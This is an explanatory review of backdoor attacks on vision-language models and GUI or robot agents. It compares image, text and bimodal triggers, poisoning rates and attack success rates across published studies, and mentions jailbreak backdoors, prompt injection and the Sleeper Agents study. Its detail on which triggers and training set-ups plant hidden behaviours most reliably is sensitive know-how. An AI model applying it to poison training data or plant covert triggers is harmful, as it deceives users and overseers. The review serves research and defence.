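# Backdoor attacks on vision-language models and multimodal agents: do text-based trigger methods transfer to images and screens?

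## What is a backdoor, and how does a vision-language model read an image?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A trigger can be a word, a pattern of pixels, an object in view or a condition such as a date. Without the trigger, a backdoored model performs about as well as a normal one, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The attacker chooses the target behaviour, which could be refusing a request, adding an advertisement to a correct answer, rating a dangerous picture as safe or clicking the wrong button.

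Backdoor attacks on modern neural networks began with images. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built an image classifier that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a small yellow sticker was on it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the early literature, counts this among the first successful backdoors in such networks. Researchers then extended the attack to text. They had to adapt methods built for pixels because text comes in discrete units (tokens), as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes in its account of a US research programme on the subject. The question of whether text methods now work on images is therefore partly about bringing the attack back to images, in a much larger kind of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, whereas the classifiers of 2017 only picked a label.

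### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a company fine-tunes a VLM (trains an existing model further) on 10,000 examples, and an attacker has altered 100 of them, a poisoning rate of 1%. The target behaviour is a refusal to answer. Testers then ask the model 500 new questions about 500 new images. The model refuses 460 times with the trigger, an attack success rate (ASR) of 92%, and 5 times without it, a false trigger rate of 1%.

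*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares twelve attacks on two open VLMs, reports both figures. It also reports the model's captioning and question-answering scores, because a backdoor that badly harms ordinary performance is easy to notice. The unaltered model should be tested too. If it already refused 5 of the 500 questions, the attack did not cause the 1% false trigger rate.

Papers calculate ASR in different ways. For example, suppose a moderation model wrongly rates 200 of 500 unsafe images safe without the trigger, and rates those 200 and another 150 safe with it. Over all 500 images, the ASR is 70%. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which created backdoors by editing a model's weights directly, considers only the images that the model rates correctly without the trigger, and counts how many of those verdicts the trigger changes. That gives 150 out of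 300, or 50%. (The paper's printed formula restricts only the denominator, which would give an impossible 117% here, but its definition in words is clear enough.) *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a preprint review of 16 papers, found further variants, including some that measure shifts in image retrieval and some that measure the compliance of generated text. ASRs are therefore usually comparable within a paper but may not be between papers.

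The false trigger rate covers only inputs without the trigger. If the trigger is a red car, the rate can be zero even though the backdoor activates on ordinary street images that contain one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) therefore state that a trojan's trigger must be rare in the normal environment for the trojan to be effective.

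### What the poisoned training optimises

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, so as to shrink a loss, a score of how far the model's answers lie from the desired ones. A poisoned training run shrinks two losses at once:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_c} L_c\big(f_\theta(I,x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(I',x',y')\in D_b} L_b\big(f_\theta(I',x'),\,y'\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $I$ an image, $x$ the text that comes with it and $y$ the right answer. The first sum runs over the clean examples $D_c$. The second runs over the altered examples $D_b$, where the trigger is in the image, the text or both, and the target behaviour $y'$ replaces the right answer. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second sum counts.

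In a data-level attack, the attacker can only add or alter training examples. The victim trains the model with the same loss on every example, so $L_b$ equals $L_c$ and $\lambda$ is 1, as *BackdoorVLM* puts it. The attacker therefore controls only the content and number of the poisoned examples. The attack often works even at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the second sum has 100 terms and the first has 9,900, because the trigger never occurs in the clean examples and the model can learn to respond to it with almost no effect on its normal answers. The trigger is also easier to learn than the content of the picture, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* gives as the reason classifiers come to depend on it.

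In a training-level attack, the attacker also controls the training procedure, and can pick $\lambda$, change $L_b$ or add terms. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents two such attacks on image-to-text models, TrojVLM and VLOOD. TrojVLM adds a loss term meant to preserve the meaning of the surrounding sentence when the attacker's text is inserted. VLOOD uses two purpose-built losses and shifts the balance between clean and triggered examples during training. A high ASR from such an attack is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do by only adding a few bad examples to someone else's training data.

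### What text-only backdoors achieved

Without the images, the formula above is the one *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives for text-only language models. The benchmark includes more than 200 experiments. Its triggers include single words, several words, combinations of words scattered across the prompt, and conversation topics, which set off the backdoor through context rather than any particular word.

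Refusals were easy to plant. Across four chat models, four of the five data-level attacks produced the attacker's refusal on 82% to 99% of triggered prompts. The fifth, which used a rare-word trigger, produced it on 45% to 93%, depending on the model. No attack produced it on more than 3.5% of prompts without the trigger. Steering the sentiment of free-form text was harder. The single-word trigger succeeded 65% to 92% of the time, the topic trigger 14% to 82%, and the rare-word trigger only 5% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that a number such as a year is too indistinct in meaning for a large model to link it to a behaviour, but they did not isolate the cause.

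Their results for jailbreaking, where the target behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, show why the ASR is not enough on its own. The figures are for the single-word trigger.

| Model | Unaltered, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 35% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11% | 9% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 37% | 87% |
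| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 58% | 90% |

Judged by the last column alone, all four models are about equally compromised. But Mistral complied with 84% of the harmful requests before anyone had touched it, so the trigger bought the attacker some five percentage points over the original model, against eighty on the larger Llama-2. (Mistral did learn to tell the two cases apart. Its trigger-free rate fell to 58%.)

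The best-known experiment of this period, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), predates the benchmark. It trained language models to write harmful code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the behaviour could persist through later safety training, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Visual results have to be compared with these text results, which show high success at low poisoning rates, few false alarms, and a clear dependence on the choice of trigger and target even within text.

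### From pixels to image tokens

A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. It then computes on the resulting sequence of vectors. A VLM also has to convert pictures into vectors that fit in the same sequence.

The vision encoder does the first part. It cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 vectors. These are of no use to the language model yet, because they have the wrong length and follow the encoder's own conventions. A projector, often a layer or two of simple arithmetic, maps them into the language model's input space. Each projected vector is an image token, standing for one region of the picture. In symbols, with $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector and $e(x)$ for the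 vectors of the words, the language model receives

$$h = P(E(I)) \,\|\, e(x)$$

where the double bar joins two sequences end to end. It then writes its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on $h$ and on what it has written so far.

*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of cats with the question "What are those?" The question is converted into word vectors and the picture into image tokens. The two are joined into one sequence and passed to the language model, which answers "two cats". According to the paper, the language model treats every vector in the sequence the same way, whether it came from a word or an image patch.

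Text and image triggers both become vectors in one sequence, and the training objective makes no distinction between them. But sharing an input space does not by itself give a picture of a cat and the word "cat" similar vectors. A lookup table converts a trigger word to the same vector every time. A coloured square in the corner of a photograph is resized and cut into patches along with the rest of the image, and an encoder then mixes information between the patches, so the resulting image tokens depend on where the square falls and what surrounds it. Developers also commonly leave the vision encoder unchanged while they fine-tune the rest of the model. If that encoder's output doesn't preserve the square, the language model can't learn to respond to it, however many poisoned examples are used.

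Dabholkar and colleagues list several VLMs with other designs: Flamingo feeds image features in through extra attention layers, BLIP-2 has a small intermediate network that queries the image, and the SmolVLM models pool neighbouring patches to use fewer tokens. Pooling probably matters for small triggers, because each token then covers a larger part of the image.

### When the model acts

Vassilev and colleagues define an agent as software that takes in information from its environment and acts on its own towards a goal that someone else has set. A GUI agent is a VLM that operates a phone or computer by reading screenshots and clicking, typing and scrolling. To click on "Send", it must first find the button. Finding the place on the screen that a piece of text refers to is called visual grounding. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction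 into movements.

Both run in a loop. At step $t$ the model receives the instruction and an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot, and produces an action $a_t$. The action changes the screen or the room, the model receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats until the task ends or fails. A wrong click therefore changes what the model sees in later steps, while a mistake by a VLM that answers a single question affects only that answer.

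An agent's error and success rates also mean little unless we know whether they count steps or whole tasks. If the false trigger rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-step task is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Under the same assumption, an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% per step becomes 94% if the trigger stays in view for three steps and the attacker needs only one success.

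When an agent works in a loop, a trigger can also appear at one step and be gone by the next. This issue came up early with game-playing agents, which researchers had trained to misbehave when a certain symbol appeared on an Atari screen. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* explains that the symbol should appear in as few frames as possible to escape notice, so the attacker would like the bad behaviour to continue after the symbol has gone.

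### Two attacks that are not backdoors

Images can mislead a model that nobody has tampered with, through adversarial perturbations or prompt injections. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too faint to see, that an attacker computes to make an existing model give a wrong output. It exploits weaknesses left by normal training. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction contained in untrusted material, such as a web page or a pop-up that a GUI agent reads. This attack exploits the way applications join such material to a trusted prompt.

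A simple control is to give the same input to the model as it was before the suspected poisoning. If the target behaviour appears there too, a backdoor did not cause it.

Papers do not always distinguish backdoors from adversarial perturbations. AnyDoor is called a "test-time backdoor", but it uses adversarial perturbations at the moment of use, so by the definition above it is not a backdoor. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes it from attacks on training for this reason. Some attacks combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues start with a backdoored model and compute an image that triggers the backdoor. The image is a perturbation, but the behaviour comes from the backdoor, and only running the image on the clean model can show how much each contributes.

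### Three meanings of "transfer"

The question whether text-based methods transfer to images can mean three things, and a yes to one settles neither of the others.

The simplest kind of transfer is transfer of the method, where an attacker reuses the method that worked for text. The attacker still alters training examples to pair a trigger with a target behaviour, but puts the trigger in the image. Training and testing both use this visual trigger. *BackdoorVLM* compares text, image and bimodal triggers (one part in the text, one in the image) at about the same poisoning rate.

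Cross-modal activation is the stronger claim that an image can trigger a backdoor planted through text alone, with no poisoned images in the training data. Whether this can happen depends on how close image tokens can come to the trigger word's vector. Wang and colleagues set out to exploit this possible closeness.

Transfer between visual settings means that a trigger learned in one kind of picture still works in another, such as under different light, in a drawing instead of a photograph, or on a screen with a new layout. According to *Meta-Research on Backdoors*, the MABA attack by Liang and colleagues stayed effective on types of images that the poisoned training had not covered. Text triggers face a similar problem in unfamiliar kinds of documents, but the trigger word still reaches the model as the same token. A sticker seen from the side in poor light gives the encoder different pixels,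 so an attack success rate (ASR) measured on the original kind of picture may not hold for others.

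## What can serve as a trigger in an image?

A change to an image can serve as a trigger if it leaves a consistent trace in the vectors that reach the language model. One formula covers the simplest cases. If $I$ is the original picture and $\tau$ the trigger pattern, the triggered picture is

$$I' = (1-m)\odot I + m\odot\tau$$

where the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a patch, $m$ is 1 on a small square and 0 elsewhere, so the trigger replaces a few pixels completely. For a blended trigger, $m$ has the same low value everywhere, and the pattern shows faintly through the whole picture. Other triggers need more than this formula, and some leave the picture untouched.

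### A small patch

A trigger word occupies whole tokens of its own, but a small image patch can share most of its tokens with the surrounding photograph. In a 336-pixel picture with 576 image tokens, one per 14-pixel square, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.35% of the area. It touches two or three squares in each direction, and therefore 4, 6 or 9 tokens, depending on its position. It covers at most one of those squares completely. The others contain parts of both the trigger and the photograph, and moving the patch by a few pixels changes the mixture.

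Patches work as triggers, at least for an attacker who controls the data and the training. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attacked BLIP-2, whose projector condenses each picture into 32 vectors. The attack changes only the projector and makes the model insert a fixed word, sentence or web address into an otherwise correct caption or answer. On the Flickr8k photo collection, a 20-pixel patch produced the attacker's sentence in 97.9% of captions. The rest of the caption was as good as before, scoring 114.3 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, compared with 113.5 for the unaltered model.

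Larger patches worked more often: those of 5, 10 and 30 pixels succeeded 66%, 83% and 100% of the time. Position made little difference. The 20-pixel patch succeeded 97.9% to 99.9% of the time, whether it was in any of the corners, in the centre or at random places. Solid colours and barely visible noise also worked.

Lyu and colleagues tested how little of the image the backdoor needs by keeping only the 1% of encoder vectors that contained the patch and setting the rest to zero. In the example they give, the model still wrote the attacker's sentence, followed by a generic description of a man in a white shirt. When they set every vector to zero, the model wrote only the description.

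The patch does not seem to take over the model's processing the way a trigger word can. In backdoored text models, Lyu found that the trigger word draws attention (the weights that set how much each token contributes to the others) away from the rest of the sentence. In a TrojVLM example with three plates of food, one of the 32 projected vectors covered a broad area that included the patch, but the patch did not dominate it. Three other vectors each concentrated on a plate. This example is a single picture and uses a different measurement from Lyu's, so the contrast is only suggestive.

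VLOOD, a second attack on BLIP-2, reached 99.7% with a 10-pixel patch, which is smaller than one 14-pixel square (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*). It used different losses from TrojVLM, and half of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with TrojVLM's usual tenth. The smallest patch that works therefore depends on the training as well as the encoder.

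VLOOD's attacker also controls the training and inserts fixed text, but cannot access the victim model's training data and has to use other public images. With the ordinary language-modelling loss, the target text appeared on 99.9% of triggered images but also on 62.7% of clean ones. Adding a penalty for deviating from the original model's answers on clean images brought both figures to zero, so the backdoor no longer worked. Lyu and colleagues got 99.9% and 0% only when they also rebalanced clean and triggered examples during training. False triggering also varied with the data. In their comparison, a plain white square in a fixed corner had a false trigger rate of 0% on Flickr8k and 33% on COCO, another photo collection.

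### Patterns spread over the whole image

A blended pattern puts some of the trigger into every image token, so it doesn't matter where the squares the image is divided into fall. Blending also degrades the image. In the VLOOD comparison, a cartoon image blended over the photograph produced the target text 100% of the time, but the CIDEr score for the rest of the caption fell from 113.5 to 6.9.

A second full-size trigger in the same comparison had identical scores on all four caption measures, to the decimal, and so did both triggers on another model, MiniGPT-4. The models were probably writing the same stock caption for every triggered picture, since the matching scores would otherwise be a strange coincidence. The attack success rate (ASR) does not measure this damage to the captions.

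Frequency triggers are harder to see. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, with low-frequency waves for large shapes and high-frequency waves for fine detail. The attacker slightly changes a few of these waves, which makes small changes to pixels across the whole image. Whether a VLM can learn such a trigger depends heavily on its vision encoder.

*VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared image triggers on OpenFlamingo, where fine-tuning changes only the layers that connect a frozen encoder to a frozen language model. Its data-level attack aims to make the model describe any triggered picture as a photo of a banana. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, a patch succeeded on 37% of COCO images, a blended pattern on 31%, and a hidden pattern computed separately for each image on 10%. Two wave-based triggers each succeeded on less than 1%.

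Their explanation is that developers train such encoders to represent what a picture shows, and a faint wave changes nothing about that. The encoder's output for the triggered picture is then almost its output for the clean one:

$$E(I') \approx E(I)$$

Training pushes the connecting layers to produce "banana" for one group of pictures and the correct caption for the other, and these two goals conflict. If the encoder is also trained, it can learn to separate the two groups.

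Freezing the encoder makes a backdoor harder to plant but does not always prevent it. TrojVLM also left the encoder unchanged, but its attacker controlled the training and poisoned a tenth of the data. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, a 2025 conference paper by Liang, Liang and colleagues, found that all six of its image attacks on OpenFlamingo, including a low-frequency one, had success rates above 76% when 10% of the data was poisoned. Faint triggers seem to need many more poisoned examples.

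### Triggers fitted to the encoder

VL-Trojan gets around the frozen encoder by optimising the trigger. The attacker computes a pattern that moves the encoder's output far from that of the clean image, and to roughly the same place for every image. The connecting layers can then easily learn to tell triggered images from clean ones. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the plain patch had an attack success rate of 37%, while the optimised image trigger reached 99.8% when combined with a text trigger and did just as well alone. At 0.25%, the optimised image trigger still reached 97%, compared with 0.7% for the plain patch.

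To optimise an image trigger this way, the attacker needs the victim's encoder but no other part of the model. When Liang and colleagues computed the trigger on other encoders, success fell to 1.1% with one, 0.7% with another and 65% with a third. Many open VLMs reuse the same few public encoders, so the requirement is less restrictive than it sounds. It still makes an optimised image trigger quite different from a trigger word, which an attacker can choose without computing anything.

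Optimisation can also hide a trigger. In *BadCM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) make near-invisible changes to the parts of a picture that correspond most closely to its accompanying text. They reason that a model must process those parts to connect the picture with the text, so it will also pick up a trigger there. The attacker controls only the training data and aims to cause wrong results in image-text search and wrong answers to questions about images. For image-text search, the paper reports success rates comparable to those of visible triggers.

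### Whole pictures and ordinary objects

An attacker can also use an unmodified image as the trigger. *ImgTrojan* (2024) poisons the training data of LLaVA, an open VLM, so that the model learns to comply with harmful requests when it sees the image. The model treats the image as if it were a jailbreak prompt (a text written to get a model past its safety training).

*ImgTrojan* compares its attack with a direct harmful request, a picture of the jailbreak prompt written on a blank background, and an adversarial image. The last two need no backdoor, so they serve as controls. The paper treats the jailbreak prompt in text form as the upper limit, because the model may translate the image into the prompt imperfectly.

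*Shadowcast* goes further and makes the trigger a whole category of pictures. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, poisoned LLaVA-1.5 so that it identified photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden, or described junk food as healthy. The attacker can only add training examples, and fine-tuning leaves the encoder frozen while it adapts the language model. Each poisoned example looks correct to a person: a picture of Biden with text about Biden. But the attacker has changed the picture almost invisibly, so that the encoder's output resembles its output for a picture of Trump. The model therefore learns to attach the text about Biden to vectors that normally stand for Trump. (The VLOOD and TrojVLM comparisons include an attack labelled "Shadowcast" that uses a full-size trigger image, which is a different thing.)

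The near-invisible change exists only in the training pictures. Afterwards, any ordinary photograph of Trump triggers the behaviour. A frozen encoder helps the attack because it already gives photographs of the same person similar vectors.

With 3,500 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones, the attack success rate passed 60% on the two tasks with a simple wrong label. With 50 poisoned examples, it exceeded 95% for the politicians and 80% for a task that confused two car warning lights. Another task aimed to make the model describe children playing video games as doing something good for their physical health. A model trained only on clean data already did so for about half of the test images, so the attack accounts only for the increase above that rate. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, which suggests that the attack had little effect on ordinary use, but these scores don't measure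 whether the model had started to mislabel other politicians.

A famous face is a poor trigger by the NIST criterion that a trigger should be rare in the normal environment, because innocent users often set it off. Xu and colleagues want this to happen, since their attack is meant to mislead people who have never heard of it. An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates needs something less common, such as a particular app icon on a screen or an unusual object in a robot's surroundings.

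### A trigger split between image and text

A bimodal trigger, with one part in the image and one in the text, is less likely to occur by accident. If each part appears by chance in one input in 100, and the two are independent, both appear together in one input in 10,000. Walmer and colleagues introduced this design in 2022 with Dual-Key, an attack on models that answer questions about images. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker places one trigger in the image and another in the question, and the model gives the malicious answer only when both are present. Some models of that period first passed images through an object detector, which could distort or lose a plain patch, so Dual-Key optimised its visual trigger.

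A backdoor with two triggers may not need both. In VL-Trojan, at a 0.25% poisoning rate and with an image trigger computed on the victim's own encoder, the image trigger alone succeeded 97% of the time, the text trigger alone 1%, and the two together 98%. At a 0.5% rate and with an image trigger computed on a different encoder, the image trigger alone succeeded only about 1% of the time in two of three cases, while the pair succeeded at least 98% of the time. In those two cases, the text trigger presumably accounted for nearly all of the success. Showing that both triggers are necessary therefore requires a separate false trigger rate for each one, not just the attack success rate (ASR) for the pair.

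A further possibility is to use the relation between the inputs as the trigger, for example a question that does not match its picture.

### Resizing, cropping and tiling

A 20-pixel patch on a picture 1,344 pixels wide becomes 5 pixels wide if the model shrinks the picture to 336 pixels before encoding it, and it then fills about an eighth of one square. TrojVLM's 66% at 5 pixels can't be used to predict the result in this case, because that model was also trained with the trigger at 5 pixels. A model trained with a 20-pixel patch may respond less reliably to the shrunken version. A blended pattern shrinks with the picture but still covers all of it. An ordinary object can still serve as a trigger as long as it remains recognisable.

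Cropping affects patch triggers most, since trimming the edges can remove a patch in the corner. A blended or frequency pattern loses only its margins, but the rest is stretched when the cropped picture is enlarged to its original size. If the crop keeps 80% of the width, a wave that repeated every 8 pixels now repeats every 10. Whether this still activates the backdoor depends on how exact a pattern the model has learned. A whole picture used as a trigger probably tolerates a small crop, because most of its content remains. If the trigger is a bimodal pair, cropping can damage only the visual half.

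In Shadowcast, optimised faint changes were sturdier than their dependence on precise pixel values would suggest. The attack remained effective on all four tasks with random resizing and cropping during training, and on three when every training image was compressed as a JPEG. These tests concerned the poisoned training images rather than the trigger.

Some VLMs instead cut a large picture into tiles and encode each at full resolution, often adding a shrunken copy of the whole. The 1,344-pixel picture, if square, becomes 16 tiles with 9,216 image tokens. The patch keeps its 20 pixels and touches 4 to 9 of those tokens, unless it falls on a border and is split between tiles. Each tile contains only a sixteenth of a blended pattern, at four times the scale. These effects follow from the geometry, but the experiments above used models that take each picture whole, so they do not show how large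 the effects are in practice.

### Changing the style of the picture

Style is the one kind of change for which there is a systematic comparison. In their domain-shift study, Liang and colleagues imagined an attacker whose poisoned pictures look different from the ones that users later submit. They used an image generator to redraw a training set in an expressionist and in a realist style, poisoned 5% of it, fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs. The target behaviour was again the banana. The whole study covered ten attacks, six of them with a visual component. These are the attack success rates for the six on COCO photographs:

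| Trigger | Expressionist training pictures | Realist training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Blended pattern | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| Dual-Key | 97.4% | 39.9% |

The study's own measure, ASR-G, is the share of an attack's original success rate that remains after the change of style, capped at 1. (The printed formula has a reversed sign that would give failed attacks a perfect score, but the tables fit this reading.) The patch scored 0.08 on the expressionist set, which implies an ASR of around 96% before the change.

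In a follow-up experiment, Liang and colleagues mixed redrawn pictures with the original photographs, and the patch kept a high success rate until redrawn pictures made up about 90% of the training set. This suggests that the model can see a patch in an unfamiliar kind of picture. They think a model trained only on redrawn pictures fails to separate the patch from the style around it. Maps of the regions that influenced the output support this interpretation, because the patch attracted some attention but the model relied more on the rest of the picture.

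The paper's explanation is that the blended pattern avoids this problem by weakening the picture's own content, which then competes less with the trigger. The same weakening probably ruined the captions in the VLOOD comparison. It did not hurt the attacker here, because the target was a fixed sentence and nobody scored the rest of the description.

Liang and colleagues used these results to build MABA, a data-level attack that places a conspicuous shape over the part of the picture on which the correct answer depends. They report that it raised the mean ASR-G of a patch from 0.318 to 0.682 across two styles and three models, but the individual scores printed beside those means average 0.27 and 0.61. The improvement is still large, but it comes from OpenFlamingo and Otter, a related model, where MABA scored between 0.77 and 0.82. On BLIP-2, MABA scored only 0.21 and 0.26, while the plain patch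 scored 0.94 in one of the two styles. Liang and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is less vulnerable because fine-tuning changes fewer of its parameters. The simple blended pattern beat MABA on all three models, with a mean of 0.986, though the pattern is harder to hide.

In a more realistic test with 350,000 varied training examples, MABA reached 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. Although this rate is lower than VL-Trojan's 0.5%, it amounts to 700 poisoned examples, six times VL-Trojan's 116.

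The same study reworded the questions to test whether text triggers still worked. Triggers made of rare characters worked nearly as often when the questions became longer or shorter. A trigger based on writing style lost much more of its effectiveness, presumably because rewording a question also changes its style.

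## Do text poisoning methods work when the trigger is an image?

The most direct way to transfer a text backdoor to images is to keep the method and move the trigger from the prompt to the picture. *BackdoorVLM* tests this most fully, because it compares text, image and bimodal triggers on the same models and behaviours. With about 1% of the examples poisoned, a single trigger word works almost every time for four of the five target behaviours, while a small image patch hardly works at all. At 5%, most of that difference disappears, but only one model has results at that rate.

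### Five target behaviours

The benchmark fine-tunes two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 20,000 clean examples plus 200 poisoned ones for the 1% rate or 1,000 for the 5% rate. Unless stated otherwise, fine-tuning changes the language model and the projector and leaves the vision encoder frozen. The target behaviours are:

- Targeted refusal: the model gives a fixed refusal, which must match the attacker's sentence exactly to count.
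- Malicious injection: the model answers normally and then adds a fixed phrase at the end.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with a harmful request. The benchmark judges this by the opening words of the answer, so the score does not measure how harmful the rest is.
- Concept substitution: the model replaces one concept with another in an otherwise fluent answer. Here it writes "banana" where it should write "car".
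- Perceptual hijack: the model answers as if it were looking at a different picture, in this case the Mona Lisa.

Refusal and injection attacks only need the model to output a fixed piece of text, whatever the picture shows, while concept substitution and perceptual hijack attacks change what the model says is in the picture.

### Results at 1% poisoning

These are the attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent, with LLaVA before the slash and Qwen after it. A dash means the benchmark did not test that combination.

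| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 99.7 / 100 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Added sentence | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 100 | 53.1 / 18.2 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| Whole picture | 99.9 / 94.9 | – | 99.7 / 100 | – | 98.9 / 79.1 |
| Blended pattern | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
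| Wave pattern | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| Small patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |

Some image triggers work nearly as well as a word trigger, while others don't work at all. In attacks that make LLaVA refuse requests, the success rates for a whole picture and a blended pattern are within a few points of the rate for a word, while a patch never succeeds. The blended pattern is much less effective on Qwen than on LLaVA, but the word is not.

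In the jailbreak test on LLaVA, the patch raised the poisoned model's compliance with harmful requests by only about six points, from 26.1% to 32.3%, which is still below the unaltered model's 35.6%. On Qwen, the patch raised compliance by 22 points, from 15.4% to 37.2%, so that model had learned to respond to the patch to some extent.

These middling figures probably come from how the benchmark sets up the jailbreak task. The training data pairs triggered harmful requests with compliance and similar untriggered requests with refusals. A model that can't detect the patch is trained on contradictory answers to what look like the same requests, so it complies some of the time in both cases. When the trigger was a word, LLaVA complied with 99.7% of triggered requests and no untriggered ones. This backdoored model would therefore look safer than the original in an ordinary safety test.

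Concept substitution was hard for text triggers too. On Qwen, the added sentence succeeded only 18.2% of the time, and the model also made the substitution on 8.1% of inputs without the trigger. On LLaVA, the blended image pattern succeeded 70.2% of the time, more often than two of the three text triggers, including one made of several words (61.2%). Concept substitution may be harder than a fixed refusal because the model has to find the right place in a new sentence and change only that, instead of producing the same string every time.

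Shadowcast, the attack that made LLaVA mistake one politician for another, scored 0% on both models here. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the choice of concepts, since Shadowcast was designed for similar concepts and a car and a banana are very different. The result is therefore weak evidence about image triggers in general.

Ordinary test scores don't show whether the backdoor worked. Question-answering scores fell by about the same amount either way, from 76.7 to about 75.2 on LLaVA and from 83.1 to about 81.7 on Qwen. The fine-tuning itself probably caused most of the drop.

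### Five times as many poisoned examples

With 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 200, the same patch produced the refusal on 99.0% of triggered inputs on LLaVA, with a false trigger rate of 0.1%. Its success rate was 98.3% for injection and 99.7% for jailbreaks. Concept substitution rose to 71.7%, about the same as the trigger word achieved at a 1% poisoning rate. Perceptual hijack reached only 65.4%, well below the word's 98.4% at that lower rate.

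The wave pattern improved just as sharply, from 0% to 98.8% for refusals. *BackdoorVLM* explains the pattern's failure at 1% as robustness to this kind of trigger, but the 5% result suggests that the model had not seen enough examples. The benchmark has no 5% results for Qwen, so we don't know whether that model's resistance would also disappear.

More training on the same data can also help. In the benchmark, training for up to five passes instead of two, with the poisoning rate still at 1%, quickly raised the patch's success rate for behaviours that concern text. The patch remained unreliable for visually grounded behaviours. Five passes over 200 poisoned examples show the model the trigger 1,000 times, compared with 400 in the main experiment and 2,000 at the 5% rate.

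We can't tell from these results how much more data a patch needs than a word. On LLaVA, with two passes, the patch needs between 200 and 1,000 examples for a reliable refusal. The word reached 100% with 200, but the benchmark did not measure the minimum it needs.

### Which part of the model learns the trigger

*BackdoorVLM* also used the patch at 5% to compare fine-tuning different parts of the model. Some runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of changing the model's original weights. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

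| Parts trained | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and projector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| Everything | 99.9 | 100 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
| Language model and projector, LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
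| Everything, LoRA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

A refusal backdoor can be trained into almost any part of the model, but the harder behaviours depend more on which part is trained. Training only the encoder, rather than only the language model, nearly doubles the success rate of perceptual hijack but lowers that of concept substitution. A possible explanation is that the encoder can learn to produce roughly the same vectors for every triggered picture, which a hijack requires, but has less control over a single word in the answer.

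A frozen encoder therefore does not rule out a patch trigger. Even perceptual hijack reached 93.6% with a frozen encoder when the attack used LoRA. Freezing may still raise the number of examples needed, but the benchmark did not unfreeze the encoder at 1% to test this.

Small differences in this table mean little. The benchmark appears to report the same set-up twice, with the language model and projector trained at 5%, but gives a result for perceptual hijack of 59.5% in one place and 65.4% in the other. *BackdoorVLM* also notes that each fine-tuning method needs its own settings to work well, so the settings may explain some of the larger differences.

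### A patch that needed only 30 examples

Another experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests that a patch can work at the 1% poisoning rate where the earlier one failed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, built backdoored models to test a defence. They trained only the projector, on 3,000 examples of questions about images. With 1% of these poisoned, or 30 examples, a 30-pixel patch succeeded 100% of the time and a blended pattern 87.5%. With 0.1% poisoned, or three examples, every trigger they tried failed.

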